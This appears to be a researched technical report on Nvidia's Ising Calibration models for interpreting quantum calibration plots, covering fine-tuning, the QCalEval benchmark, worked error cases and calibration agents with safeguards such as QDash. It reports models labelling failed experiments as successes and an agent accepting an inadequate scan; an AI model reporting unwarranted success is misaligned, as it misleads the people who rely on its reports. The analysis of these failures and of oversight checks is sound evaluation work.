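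Nvidia has published recipes for the underlying models. Its guide *Gemma 4* lists several for the 31-billion-parameter model, with medical images as the sample data. Version 1.5 of Ising Calibration has the same architecture, so a laboratory should be able to start from one of these recipes and substitute the Ising weights, though it would have to test this itself. The closest guide for version 1 is Nvidia's *Fine-Tune Qwen3.5-VL*, whose main example trains a 397-billion-parameter model on 256 graphics processors. A laboratory would have to scale that down considerably.

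The most detailed guide, Nvidia's *Fine-Tune Gemma 4 31B on CORD-v2 Receipts*, gives a rough idea of the data and computing time needed. It uses 800 scanned receipts for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Training takes 15 to 45 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, depending on the number of steps. In a check of 20 test receipts, the trained model read 63 of 68 fields correctly.

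Calibration plots are harder because the model has to both read values from an image and judge whether the experiment worked. Still, 1,000 plots would be a reasonable number to start with. For ten experiments with five kinds of result each, that gives 20 plots per kind of result. If the laboratory wants only a diagnosis, each plot needs just one status code.

Old records may not contain enough failures. An engineer can produce some on purpose by moving the drive off the qubit's frequency, shortening the scan or turning up the power. The engineer then knows the cause of each failure, as in a simulation, but the noise is real. The laboratory can also write its own simulators, following Nvidia's three steps, and keep its real plots for testing.

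Full fine-tuning changes all the weights of the language model. A cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each selected weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. The language model in Gemma 4 31B represents each token as a list of 5,376 numbers, and a square matrix of that width has 28.9 million entries. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, they have 172,000 entries in total, or 0.6% as many. Training fewer entries saves memory, and the laboratory can later remove the addition to recover the original model. Nvidia's list for Gemma 4 31B includes a LoRA recipe.

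No laboratory appears to have reported fine-tuning Ising Calibration on its own plots. Quantum Computing Report's *IQM Automates Quantum Calibration with NVIDIA Ising to Support Enterprise Adoption* calls the models IQM uses "fine-tuned" but doesn't say who fine-tuned them, so the word may refer to Nvidia's own training.

### Holding back plots for a fair test

A laboratory should set aside its test plots before it trains anything or chooses examples for the prompt. Splitting the plots at random can make the test score misleading. If an engineer scanned the same qubit 20 times in one night, some of those scans would end up in the training set and others in the test set, and the model could score well by recognising near-duplicates.

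It is safer to keep all plots from one calibration run in the same set, either training or test. For retuning, the laboratory can train on older runs and test on later ones. Bringing up a new design calls for a harder test, on a chip whose plots were all left out of training. Holding back a whole experiment, as Cao and colleagues did with their 9-billion-parameter model, shows how well the model performs on a new kind of plot.

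The laboratory also needs a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. In Nvidia's receipt guide, the validation error was lowest after 200 steps, or about two passes through the training receipts, although the training error was still falling at the last check, after 300 steps. The guide recommends keeping the version with the lowest validation error. The laboratory should not use the test plots to make that decision.

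If a model gets 80% of 100 test plots right, its score has a standard error of four percentage points, so small improvements could be due to chance. With 400 test plots, the standard error falls to two points. The mix of results in the test set also affects the score. If 90% of the plots show successful experiments, a model that always answers "SUCCESS" scores 90%. Counting missed failures and false alarms separately shows that such a model misses every failure.

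### When fine-tuning weakens the use of examples

A laboratory can fine-tune the model and still add examples to the prompt, but the two together may help less than their separate gains suggest. With examples in the prompt, Nvidia's trained version 1.5 scores 8.1 points higher than the original Gemma at extracting parameters but 8.9 points lower at free-text analysis. Including examples in a laboratory's own training set is sensible, but it may not prevent a similar drop, since a third of Nvidia's training questions contained them.

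Cao and colleagues conclude that zero-shot training degrades performance with examples, but their results for the 9-billion-parameter model show this only for free-text analysis. Parameter extraction and diagnosis improved slightly.

A laboratory can test the effect of fine-tuning by running the same plots through the model before and after, with and without examples each time, and scoring each question separately. The original Gemma 4 31B is worth testing too, especially if the laboratory wants written analysis. If fine-tuning improves diagnosis but weakens analysis, a laboratory that used LoRA can switch the added weights on for diagnosis and off for analysis, so it needs to keep only one full copy of the model.

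## Testing how well the model reads plots

Nearly all the published evidence on Ising Calibration's accuracy comes from one benchmark, QCalEval, which Nvidia developed with its partners. Nvidia says they created it because no standard test of this kind existed. Anyone can download the plots, answers and scoring scripts to check the scores, but it is harder to judge how well those scores predict performance on other plots.

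### The plots in QCalEval

QCalEval has 243 samples. Each has one or more plots from a single experiment and a correct answer to each of the six questions, so a full zero-shot test produces 1,458 answers. The samples cover 22 experiment families and 87 scenario types. A scenario type is one kind of result within a family, such as a $T_1$ scan that stops too early.

Cao and colleagues count 186 simulated samples and 57 from real hardware in the benchmark. Some of the hardware data came from superconducting devices at NEXUS, an underground facility run by the American physics laboratory Fermilab, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern and Fermilab Quantum Data Helps Build a New AI Benchmark*. On the model card for version 1.5, Nvidia leaves out the hardware samples and describes the whole benchmark as synthetic, with labels taken from the simulation settings.

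Superconducting qubits account for 198 samples, neutral atoms for 30 and electrons on helium for 15. The largest family, simulated Rabi oscillations, has 21 samples, but two of the neutral-atom families have only two each. One mistake in a family that small lowers its score by 50 points, so scores for individual families are only a rough guide.

Most families have one successful scenario and several kinds of failure. The benchmark therefore contains far more failed experiments than a laboratory would expect when retuning a working processor. Cao and colleagues chose this balance because catching failures matters most in practice.

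Testing with example plots requires at least two samples of the same scenario type, one to show and one to ask about. Seven scenario types have only one sample, which leaves 236 samples for this part of the test. The model answers three questions about each, for 708 answers.

### Writing and scoring the answers

Experts wrote a brief description of each plot and its main features. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, independently expanded these notes into full answers. The models also wrote checklists for scoring free-text answers. Experts then reviewed every case where the two models disagreed and a random sample of those where they agreed. A mistake that both models made could go uncorrected if it fell outside that sample.

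| Question | Scoring |
|---|---|
| Description | half for the right plot type and axis scales, half for three to five visual features on a checklist |
| Outcome | right or wrong, from four labels |
| Significance | three key points, each worth nothing, half or full marks |
| Fit reliability | right or wrong, from three labels |
| Parameters | average score across the fields, within set tolerances |
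| Diagnosis | right or wrong, from the status codes for that experiment |

The overall score is the average of the six. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which drafted the answers and were tested themselves, also judged the checklist items, and Cao and colleagues averaged their verdicts. This could have favoured the two models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which did no marking, got the highest score for significance both with and without examples.

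The diagnosis score covers only the status code. A model could correctly report that a DRAG crossing is off-centre, suggest a useless new scan range, and still get full marks. The range matters as much as the code when a program runs the next scan automatically.

Some low scores are close to what a model could get without looking at the plot. "No fit" is the correct answer for 31.7% of the samples, so a model that always gave that answer would score 31.7 for fit reliability. Cao and colleagues report no score for physicists, which makes it hard to say how far a score of 75 is from expert performance.

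### Scores with and without example plots

Cao and colleagues tested 18 models in April 2026, including version 1. The table below shows the main zero-shot results. It also includes scores for version 1.5 and its compressed form, taken from Nvidia's model card and *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B NVFP4* (2026). All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Description | Fit reliability | Outcome | Diagnosis | Significance | Parameters | Average |
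|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising Calibration 1 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 67.1 | 75.3 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (base of version 1) | 86.8 | 52.7 | 39.9 | 50.6 | 45.7 | 57.8 | 55.5 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 66.3 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 68.4 | 74.5 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5, compressed | 86.1 | 85.6 | 57.6 | 71.6 | 57.4 | 67.4 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (base of version 1.5) | 85.6 | 82.7 | 54.3 | 62.1 | 59.8 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
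| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 84.4 | 57.2 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8 | 76.1 | 49.0 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

The other 12 models averaged between 38.9 and 68.2.

All the models in the table describe plots well, with scores between 85 and 91. They differ much more in interpreting plots, which is also where Nvidia's training helped most. Version 1 gave the right diagnosis for 183 of the 243 samples, compared with 123 for its base model.

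With example plots in the prompt, the order changes:

| Model | Significance | Parameters | Diagnosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising Calibration 1 | 31.2 | 59.8 | 42.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (base of version 1) | 33.4 | 64.4 | 33.9 | 43.9 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 | 71.7 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 81.2 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5, compressed | 69.9 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (base of version 1.5) | 80.6 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
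| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3 | 84.5 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 89.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 72.9 | 81.4 | 78.4 |

Version 1 does much worse when the prompt includes example plots. Its diagnosis score falls from 75.3 to 42.4, and its significance score drops by more than half. On parameter extraction with an example, it scores 59.8, below its base model's 64.4. Laboratories using version 1 would do better to leave example plots out.

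The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, already had this weakness. In a separate test on four experiment families with five scenario types each, Cao and colleagues varied the number of examples. The model diagnosed 23.8% of the plots correctly with no examples and 46.6% with one, but 30.7% with two and 19.6% with five. With five possible answers, random guessing would give 20%. The decline starts at the second example, so the number of images alone doesn't explain it. The model seems unable to work out which of several examples the new plot resembles.

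### Version 1's lead over the general models

At the launch, Nvidia announced that version 1 beat GPT-5.4 by 14.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 by 9.68% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.27%. The leads are 10.1, 6.9 and 2.4 points. Dividing each lead by the average of the two models' scores reproduces Nvidia's percentages. Dividing by the rival's score, which is more usual, would give slightly larger figures.

Version 1's narrow lead over Gemini depends heavily on the outcome question, where it is 9.9 points ahead. Without that question, version 1 averages 76.2 and Gemini averages 75.3.

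The outcome question also partly tests whether a model has learned QCalEval's own labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B diagnosed every resonator sample correctly, including scans that show no signal. Yet no general model scored above 10% on the outcome question for the no-signal scans. At least those four models identified the missing signal but usually didn't choose the benchmark's correct label. Some of version 1's lead comes from Nvidia's training, which taught it which label goes with which result.

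Version 1 scores nine points below Gemini on parameter extraction. The gap matters less to a laboratory that gets its parameters from fitting software and uses the model only to decide whether to trust them.

### Training on all 22 families

According to Cao and colleagues, version 1's training data contained no images from QCalEval. It did include simulated plots from all 22 experiment families, with the same questions and labels as in the test. QCalEval therefore tests version 1 on new plots of familiar kinds, while a general model has only a few lines of background text for each experiment.

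A laboratory that runs one of these 22 experiments wants a specialised model to be familiar with it, but laboratories that run other experiments can't expect the same advantage.

A large part of version 1's improvement in diagnosis may not carry over to unfamiliar experiments. In trials on a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model, which was tested on experiment families left out of its training, the training sequence later used for version 1 raised the average score by 8.6 points and the diagnosis score by 4.8. Version 1 itself, trained on every family, gained 19.2 and 24.7 points over its base model. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two base models and the test plots were different.

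Cao and colleagues don't publish version 1's score on the 57 hardware samples separately, so it is also unclear whether the model reads real plots as accurately as simulated ones. Among the other models they tested on Rabi plots, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on hardware samples, diagnosing 91% of them correctly compared with 67% of the simulated ones, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did worse on hardware samples, with 36% compared with 52%.

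### Where version 1.5's gain came from

In July, Nvidia announced that version 1.5 was 86.68% better than version 1 when the prompt included examples. The published scores are 44.5 for version 1 and 81.2 for version 1.5, a gain of about 82.5%. Nvidia's figure would require a score of about 43.5 for version 1, which may have come from a new run.

Either way, the improvement is large, but it came from the change of base model. With examples, Gemma 4 31B scored 81.2 both before Nvidia trained it and afterwards, as version 1.5. Nvidia's training had also barely raised version 1's average with examples, from 43.9 to 44.5. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, so a laboratory could have used it to get the same average before either version of Ising Calibration came out.

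The averages are equal because two changes cancel out. Training raised the score for parameter extraction from 76.9 to 85.0 and lowered the score for written analysis of significance from 80.6 to 71.7. Diagnosis barely changed, going from 203 correct answers out of 236 to 205. With good examples in the prompt, version 1.5 is therefore the better choice for a laboratory that needs parameter values, and the original Gemma is better for one that needs written explanations.

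When the model was given no examples, the training raised its average score from 68.8 to 74.5 and its diagnosis score from 62.1 to 76.5. This makes version 1.5 most useful to a laboratory that has no labelled plots yet.

However, version 1.5 scored 0.2 points lower than version 1 in this mode. It was 5.9 points better at extracting parameters but 4.1 points worse at judging fits. Nvidia's July post describes the new model as "outperforming all open models out of the box", although version 1 is also an open model by Nvidia's definition.

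Without examples, the compressed version scores 3.5 points lower on average than the uncompressed version, with larger drops of 8.7 points on the outcome question and 4.9 on diagnosis. This puts it only 2.2 points ahead of the uncompressed Gemma. With examples, it loses less than one point.

### How small a difference 243 samples can show

If a model gets 75% of 243 diagnoses right, the 95% margin of error is

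$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{243}} \approx 0.054$$

or about 5 points either way. On a different set of 243 similar plots, the same model could easily score 71 or 79.

The margin of error for the average of all six questions depends on how closely a model's results on them are related. For version 1's average, the margin would be about 2 points if the results were independent, and about 5 points if the model always failed all six questions about a plot when it failed one. The actual margin is probably between the two.

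Both estimates assume that the samples are independent, but QCalEval has nearly three samples per scenario type, and some resemble each other closely. In the extreme case, a model would get the samples of each type either all right or all wrong. The benchmark would then give only 87 independent results, and the margin for a score of 75% would be about 9 points.

By this standard, the 0.2-point difference between the two versions of Ising Calibration is no evidence that either is better, and version 1's 2.4-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain. The 24.7-point gain in diagnosis over its base model is far too large to be due to chance.

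Because every model answered questions about the same plots, a paired comparison could settle some of the closer cases. It counts only the plots that one model got right and the other got wrong. In diagnosis, version 1 was right 183 times, ten more than Gemini's 173. Suppose there were 14 plots that only one of the two got right, 12 for version 1 and two for Gemini. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 1% of the time, so the lead would be convincing. If there were 70 such plots, split 40 to 30, the lead would still be ten, but equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time.

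The published averages don't show which of these is closer to the truth. Nvidia's scripts save each model's answer to every question, so a laboratory that runs two models can make the paired comparison itself.

### Results since April

Newer general models have come out since the April test. In its July post, Nvidia says the compressed version 1.5 is comparable with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls leading closed models. The post's text gives no scores for either model, and the model cards compare version 1.5 only with Gemma.

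The April results are a reason to be cautious about this claim. The compressed version scores 1.3 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro without examples and 4.9 points below with examples. It could match the newer closed models only if they were no better at reading calibration plots than the best of their predecessors. That is possible, but showing it would require the newer models' scores on each question.

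Two other research groups have published QCalEval scores that appear to rival Ising Calibration's, but both had an advantage that the April models lacked. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an external memory and ran it through the benchmark several times. After each pass, the system checked the answers and stored the successful ones in the memory. The overall score rose from 67.8 to 80.4. The researchers never put the official answers in the prompt, but the memory could hold the model's own correct answer to a question it was about to see again. The result shows that a model can improve with feedback on familiar plots, which is useful for retuning, but the score isn't comparable with one from a single attempt at new plots.

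In *RiverONE*, Ma, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 4.6 billion parameters, that scored 72.5 without examples. It beat version 1 on four of the six questions, including diagnosis, where it scored 77.4, but did much worse on description (68.7) and significance (41.0). Its training included 4,326 new questions about QCalEval's own images, so the model may have studied the same plots it was later tested on.

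Ma and colleagues also claim that a compressed version with 1.9 billion parameters keeps at least 95% of version 1's performance, but it scores 64.45 in their table, or 86% of version 1's score. The uncompressed model reaches 97%. Their results include four general models that weren't in the April test. GLM-5V-Turbo scored 57.7, and three small InternVL3.5 models scored between 32.1 and 42.9.

### A DRAG plot with no signal

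Besides the averages, Cao and colleagues publish several wrong answers in full, including GPT-5.4's answers about a plot from a failed DRAG calibration. The points in the plot are widely scattered, and both fitted lines are almost flat. The point where the lines cross would normally give the size of the pulse correction, but here it has no physical meaning.

| Question | GPT-5.4's answer | Correct answer | Score |
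|---|---|---|---|
| Description | scatter plot with two sets of points and fitted lines | much the same | 85 |
| Outcome | Suboptimal parameters | Apparatus issue | 0 |
| Significance | inconclusive, weakly calibrated | no meaningful crossing | 8 |
| Fit reliability | Unreliable | Unreliable | 100 |
| Parameters | −0.0117, clear crossing | "Unreliable", no clear crossing | 0 |
| Diagnosis | SUCCESS | NO_SIGNAL | 0 |

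GPT-5.4 correctly described the fit as unreliable, with weak slopes and large scatter. But when next prompted for a value, it gave one read off the point where the lines cross. Its diagnosis stated that the lines "clearly cross within the sweep window" and labeled the calibration a success. A program that acted on this answer would set the pulse correction to a value taken from noise.

The prompt may have contributed, because its background text defines success as a crossing clearly observable in the sweep window, and GPT-5.4 applied that definition almost literally. A physicist would take for granted that the lines first have to follow the data. A laboratory that writes its own prompts could state this requirement.

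Software could catch the contradiction between GPT-5.4's answers on the fit and the diagnosis by rejecting "SUCCESS" for any plot whose fit the model has called unreliable. This check wouldn't catch GPT-5.4's errors on the coupler map whose fitted line misses the bright curves, because the model called the fit reliable and the experiment a success, answers that don't contradict each other.

GPT-5.4's average score for the DRAG plot was 32 out of 100, even though its diagnosis was wrong and the value it extracted was worthless. It earned nearly all of those points by describing the plot and rejecting the fit. A laboratory that wants to automate decisions should therefore check the diagnosis score separately from the average.

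### A Ramsey measurement with beating

In the second example, Cao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general models, a Ramsey measurement of a qubit's frequency. The sample has two plots, one of the fringe over time and one of its frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency is present in the signal.

The fringe shows beating, meaning it repeatedly grows and shrinks instead of fading steadily. But the software had fitted a single frequency and printed the resulting numbers on the plot.

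| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | both plots described correctly | the same | 100 |
| Outcome | Expected behavior | Anomalous behavior | 0 |
| Significance | clear oscillations, one unambiguous frequency | beating between two frequencies | 8 |
| Fit reliability | Unreliable | Unreliable | 100 |
| Parameters | coherence time 15.7 microseconds, detuning 0.703 MHz, 17 fringes | first two "Unreliable", 18 fringes | 33 |
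| Diagnosis | SUCCESS | BEATING | 0 |

Gemini counted the fringes almost correctly and got a third of the marks for parameters. It copied the other two values from the text on the plot, although neither is trustworthy. It did call the fit unreliable, but attributed this to a slower oscillation in the data that the fit had missed. It never mentioned beating, even though "BEATING" was one of the five status codes in the diagnosis prompt.

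In its diagnosis, Gemini described the changing height of the fringe as a "well-defined decay envelope", the smooth fading that a healthy qubit would show. An engineer who accepted this would store a single frequency for the qubit, even though it has two.

Ramsey plots are difficult for every model whose results Cao and colleagues break down by family. Gemini correctly diagnosed half of the frequency measurements and a third of the coherence-time measurements. GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed a quarter and a fifth, respectively.

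### The tendency to report success

In both examples, a general model called a failed experiment a success. Cao and colleagues call this tendency optimistic bias and found it throughout the April test. In 85% of wrong diagnoses, the model reported success for an experiment that had failed. On the outcome question, the models labelled 60.7% of the "Suboptimal parameters" cases as "Expected behavior".

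Missed failures are worse for calibration than false alarms. A false alarm leads to a repeated scan, but a missed failure puts a bad value into the processor's settings, and later measurements may depend on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 70 of its 243 diagnoses wrong. If the 85% figure applied to it, it would have classified about 60 failed experiments as successes.

The bias is strongest where a failed experiment looks much like a successful one. A Rabi oscillation that is too fast for the scan still looks like a regular wave, and a $T_1$ curve that stops too early still slopes downwards. A resonator scan with no dip looks obviously different from one with a dip, so the models diagnosed it easily.

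Examples help, at least for the better general models. On four families that included DRAG and Ramsey, Gemini's diagnosis score rose from 44.4 without examples to 84.7 with five. This suggests that Gemini could already detect the relevant features but needed examples to identify which of them indicated a failure. Nvidia's training provides the same kind of information through thousands of simulated failures, so it should also reduce the bias.

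The published data on Ising Calibration are too sparse to confirm this. Version 1 made 60 diagnosis errors, so it mistook at most 60 failed experiments for successes. Its base model made 120 errors, and if 85% of them were of this kind, it missed about 100 failures. Training therefore probably reduced the number of missed failures, but they could still make up 85% or more of version 1's errors, and of the 57 errors that version 1.5 made.

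Cao and colleagues report that version 1 never made the mistake, common among weaker models, of labelling a plot "Unreliable" when it had no fitted curve. It still misjudged fit reliability for 23 samples, and the published figures don't show how many of these were bad fits that it accepted.

No one has published either version's scores for each experiment family, so it isn't known how well either one reads DRAG plots with no signal or Ramsey plots with beating. Anyone with the weights could test this by running Nvidia's scripts. The output lists the model's answers beside each sample's name, and names such as "drag_failure_no_signal_a" include the correct diagnosis.

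## Running the model inside a calibration loop

Ising Calibration only produces text, so a laboratory needs other software to turn its answers into changes on the processor. An agent chooses the experiments, and measurement software operates the instruments. One pass through the loop, for a Ramsey measurement of a qubit's frequency, could go like this:

1. The agent chooses the experiment and its settings, such as the length of the scan and the deliberate detuning.
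2. The measurement software plays the pulses, averages the results, fits a curve and draws the plot.
3. The agent sends the plot to Ising Calibration, with the background text and the list of status codes.
4. The model replies with a status code and, if the scan failed, a suggested new range.
5. The agent accepts the result, repeats the scan with different settings, or goes back to an earlier experiment.
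6. If the agent accepts, the measurement software stores the fitted frequency, and later pulses on that qubit use it.

The calibration changes only in the last step. The stored number should come from the fit because it is more precise than a value the model reads from an image.

*Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same loop in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with an agent in place of the researcher. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both to read the plots and to operate the measurement software. Ising Calibration doesn't support tool calling, so the agent has to be a separate program, with or without a second language model.

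For a simple experiment, an ordinary script can be the agent. It needs little more than a table of responses, such as this one for a DRAG scan:

| Status code | Next step |
|---|---|
| SUCCESS | accept the fitted crossing, if it passes the other checks |
| OPTIMAL_NOT_CENTERED | shift the range and scan again |
| NO_SIGNAL | go back to the pulse strength, then the qubit frequency |

A second language model is more useful when a failure has several possible causes. A missing signal could come from a wrong frequency, a weak pulse or poor readout, and earlier results may show which is most likely. A script can also trace a failure back to an earlier calibration step if it has a dependency graph like the one in Google's Optimus.

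### Nvidia's agent blueprint

Nvidia publishes the Quantum Calibration Agent Blueprint as a starting point for such a system. In its July post, Nvidia describes the blueprint as a script that sets up an agent with Ising Calibration 1.5 and the NeMo Agent Toolkit, Nvidia's software library for building agents. The blueprint also supports other models, including large ones hosted by their developers, so a laboratory can compare Ising Calibration with a general model without rebuilding the agent.

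Nvidia's *About Agents* explains that the toolkit connects agents to tools and data sources, and that a YAML file describes how the agent behaves. The same page lists these workflows under "Legacy", so a laboratory starting now should check which format Nvidia plans to keep supporting.

Any calibration agent needs tools that run an experiment with chosen settings, return the plot and the fit, and store an accepted value. Each laboratory has to connect these tools to its own control system. Nvidia reports in its launch post that partners have connected the workflow to a wide range of control software and have also used it through coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code.

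Writing down what the physicists know can take longer than connecting the tools. Yankelevich and colleagues spent several months working out what information their agent needed. They ended up with a written "skill" for each measurement, containing template code, the calibrations that must come first, advice on settings, common physical causes of failure, and example plots of good and bad results. They also gave the agent the chip design and the source code of the measurement software. A laboratory that uses Ising Calibration could put the example plots in the model's prompt and give the rest to the agent.

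### k-agents, an earlier system

A similar loop had run on a quantum processor before Nvidia released Ising Calibration. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, a system that divides the work among several kinds of agent. Cao and Zhang later led the work on QCalEval, and the QCalEval paper identifies plot reading as a key bottleneck in systems like k-agents.

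An execution agent splits a written procedure into stages. Each stage has one instruction and a rule for what comes next, such as "continue if the Rabi experiment succeeds, otherwise adjust the settings and retry". The agent handles one stage at a time without rereading the whole history, because language models become less reliable as their input grows.

Translation agents turn each instruction into code. Each one covers a single experiment or procedure, and the system calls on those whose sample instructions most resemble the new one. It represents every instruction as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores each translation agent by

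$$S = \max_i \; E \cdot E_i$$

where $E$ is the embedding of the new instruction and $E_i$ are those of the agent's samples. The chosen agents propose code, and the execution agent picks the best proposal. With GPT-4o, the best of the language models tested, translation was 97% accurate on a test set of 80 instructions.

Inspection agents read the plots, a job Ising Calibration could take over. To add an experiment to k-agents, a physicist writes it as a Python class with notes on its purpose and settings, then attaches a description of a good result to the function that draws the plot. The physicist can also attach example plots, which improved the inspections considerably. Combining the report on the plot with one based on the fit improved them further in some cases.

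In their preprint, *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing*, Cao and colleagues tested the system on three neighbouring qubits of a 16-qubit superconducting processor. They first moved one qubit's settings away from their best values and asked the system to recalibrate it. The first Ramsey scan had too few oscillations, so the inspection agent recommended making it 0.1 microseconds longer. The second scan showed about four, within the required range of three to ten. The pulse-strength and DRAG measurements then passed too.

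The system finished with randomized benchmarking, which runs random sequences of gates and measures how errors build up. The gate fidelity was 99.869%, or about 1.3 errors per 1,000 gates.

Next, the system searched for a two-qubit gate that works by driving both qubits with the same off-resonance tone. Cao and colleagues thought the hardest part was judging whether each attempt had worked. One inspection agent looked for two clear, symmetric peaks in a frequency spectrum, while another checked that the drive had not disturbed the control qubit. At 4,830 MHz, the attempt failed both checks. The system settled on 4,726 MHz after three hours, with a limit of 100 experiments. The language models processed about 1.4 million tokens and generated 168,000, at a cost of less than $5.

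The system then used the calibrated gates to put three qubits into a GHZ state, a superposition of all three in 0 and all three in 1. The fidelity was 83.83%. Any fidelity above 50% shows that all three qubits are entangled, but this result still reflects substantial errors.

These demonstrations show that the loop can work on hardware, but they are too few to show how often it fails. The system also relies on well-organised code and documents. A user can stop the whole program but can't interrupt an individual step, so if an inspection goes wrong during a long run, a physicist may have to abandon the run to correct it.

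### Six readings in a row

A qubit's calibration depends on several plots, so even a fairly accurate reader can make a mistake along the way. Without example plots, version 1.5 diagnosed 76.5% of the QCalEval samples correctly. If six readings were independent and each had that chance of being right, the chance that all six were right would be

$$0.765^6 \approx 0.20$$

or 20%. With example plots the score is 86.9%, which gives 43%. To get six correct readings 90% of the time, the model would need to be right about 98.3% of the time on each plot.

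These figures don't estimate how often a real calibration would succeed, because QCalEval is weighted towards failed experiments. The calculation also counts false alarms as heavily as missed failures, even though a repeated scan can fix a false alarm.

Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. The MIT agent completed 40 target measurements on four fixed-frequency qubits, and researchers stepped in to improve only four of those measurements. On a frequency-tunable qubit on the same chip, which gave a much fainter signal, the agent needed repeated help with one type of measurement. Ising Calibration might similarly read many clear plots correctly but keep misreading one difficult kind. Asking it about the same plot again would probably give the same wrong answer.

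A more useful calculation looks at the scans that the agent accepts. Let $f$ be the share of scans that fail, $m$ the share of failures that the model misses, and $a$ the share of good scans that it wrongly rejects. The share of accepted scans that are bad is then

$$b = \frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)(1-a)}$$

and the chance that six accepted scans are all good is $(1-b)^6$. Nobody has published $m$ or $a$ for Ising Calibration. Suppose that it misses 30% of failures and rejects 5% of good scans, and that each rejection leads to a new scan with the same chance of failing:

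| | Retuning, 10% of scans fail | Bring-up, 50% of scans fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted scans that are bad | 3.4% | 24% |
| All six accepted scans are good | 81% | 19% |
| All six are good, with an extra check | 93% | 55% |

The extra check in the last row catches two-thirds of the failures that the model misses and never rejects a good scan. The model is much safer for retuning than for bring-up because retuning produces fewer bad scans. Even in retuning, nearly one qubit in five would end up with a bad value if nothing else checked the model's answers.

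### Checks before and after a change

The simplest checks, which scripts already use, are a threshold for fit quality, called a fit gate, and an allowed range for each value. According to Quantum Computing Report's *Q-CTRL Integrates NVIDIA Ising to Scale Physics-Informed Quantum Autonomy*, Q-CTRL applies fixed, physics-based rules to the model's output.

A fit gate and a plot reader can miss different failures, so they work well together. But both could miss the hidden second frequency in the Ramsey scan described earlier. A longer scan would show the signal coming back.

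A confirming measurement is the strongest check, provided that it doesn't share the weakness of the first measurement. After changing a pulse's strength, for example, the agent can apply the pulse many times in a row to magnify any error. Randomized benchmarking can then show whether the gates have improved overall. If they have got worse, the agent should restore the old settings. It needs to save a complete set before it starts, because restoring a single value may not be enough if later measurements have already used the new one.

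QDash, software for managing calibrations, builds several of these checks into an experimental agent mode, described in *Agent calibration*. The agent works on one qubit at a time. Before it can use the hardware, an operator approves a session that fixes the qubit, the permitted experiments, the range for each setting, the minimum fit quality, the maximum number of actions and an expiry time. In the documentation's example, the agent may take up to 20 actions, and QDash rejects any $T_1$ fit with an R-squared below 0.9.

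QDash takes the candidate value from the measurement software's result. The agent "must never substitute its own numeric candidate", so a language model can't introduce a number that it has misread or invented. After each step, the agent receives one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| pass | every requested stage succeeded | the agent can continue |
| retry | the measurement didn't start or finish in time | QDash retries automatically only if the measurement never started |
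| rollback | the value failed a range or quality check | QDash doesn't use the value, and may run an approved recovery step |
| human escalation | a rule, a save or a later verification failed | a person investigates |

QDash uses "retry" for problems with running the measurement and "rollback" for completed scans with a bad fit. It handles timeouts cautiously because a measurement that has already started may still be running, and a second one could interfere with it.

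When QDash runs a series of experiments, it can wait until the last experiment passes and then save all the new values together, so a series that fails halfway leaves the stored calibration unchanged. When a laboratory applies a value to the control system's files, QDash reads the files back to confirm the change. It also keeps an audit record of its decisions. The QDash documentation recommends a supervised trial on one qubit before the first real run.

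QDash's checks are numerical, so a laboratory could add Ising Calibration to check the plots as well. The safest arrangement would let the model block a value that passed the numerical checks but not approve one that failed them. The log should include the plot, the prompt, the full reply and the model version, so an engineer can later find every value affected by a faulty prompt.

People still have to handle cases that the checks don't cover. In the tunable-qubit measurement at MIT, the agent accepted a scan that the researcher considered inadequate. The researcher pointed out that the qubit's line had probably left the scanned frequency range at larger flux values, and the agent then ran wider scans and found the line. A rule to request help after three unsuccessful scans wouldn't have caught this, because the agent had counted the scan as a success. A separate check that the line stays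 within the scanned range would have been more useful.

Cao and colleagues think agents are very unlikely to seriously damage their superconducting processor, because a failed experiment can usually be repeated. Other hardware may be easier to damage, and a laboratory should enforce its safety limits in the control system, where the agent can't change them.

### Where the model runs and how fast it answers

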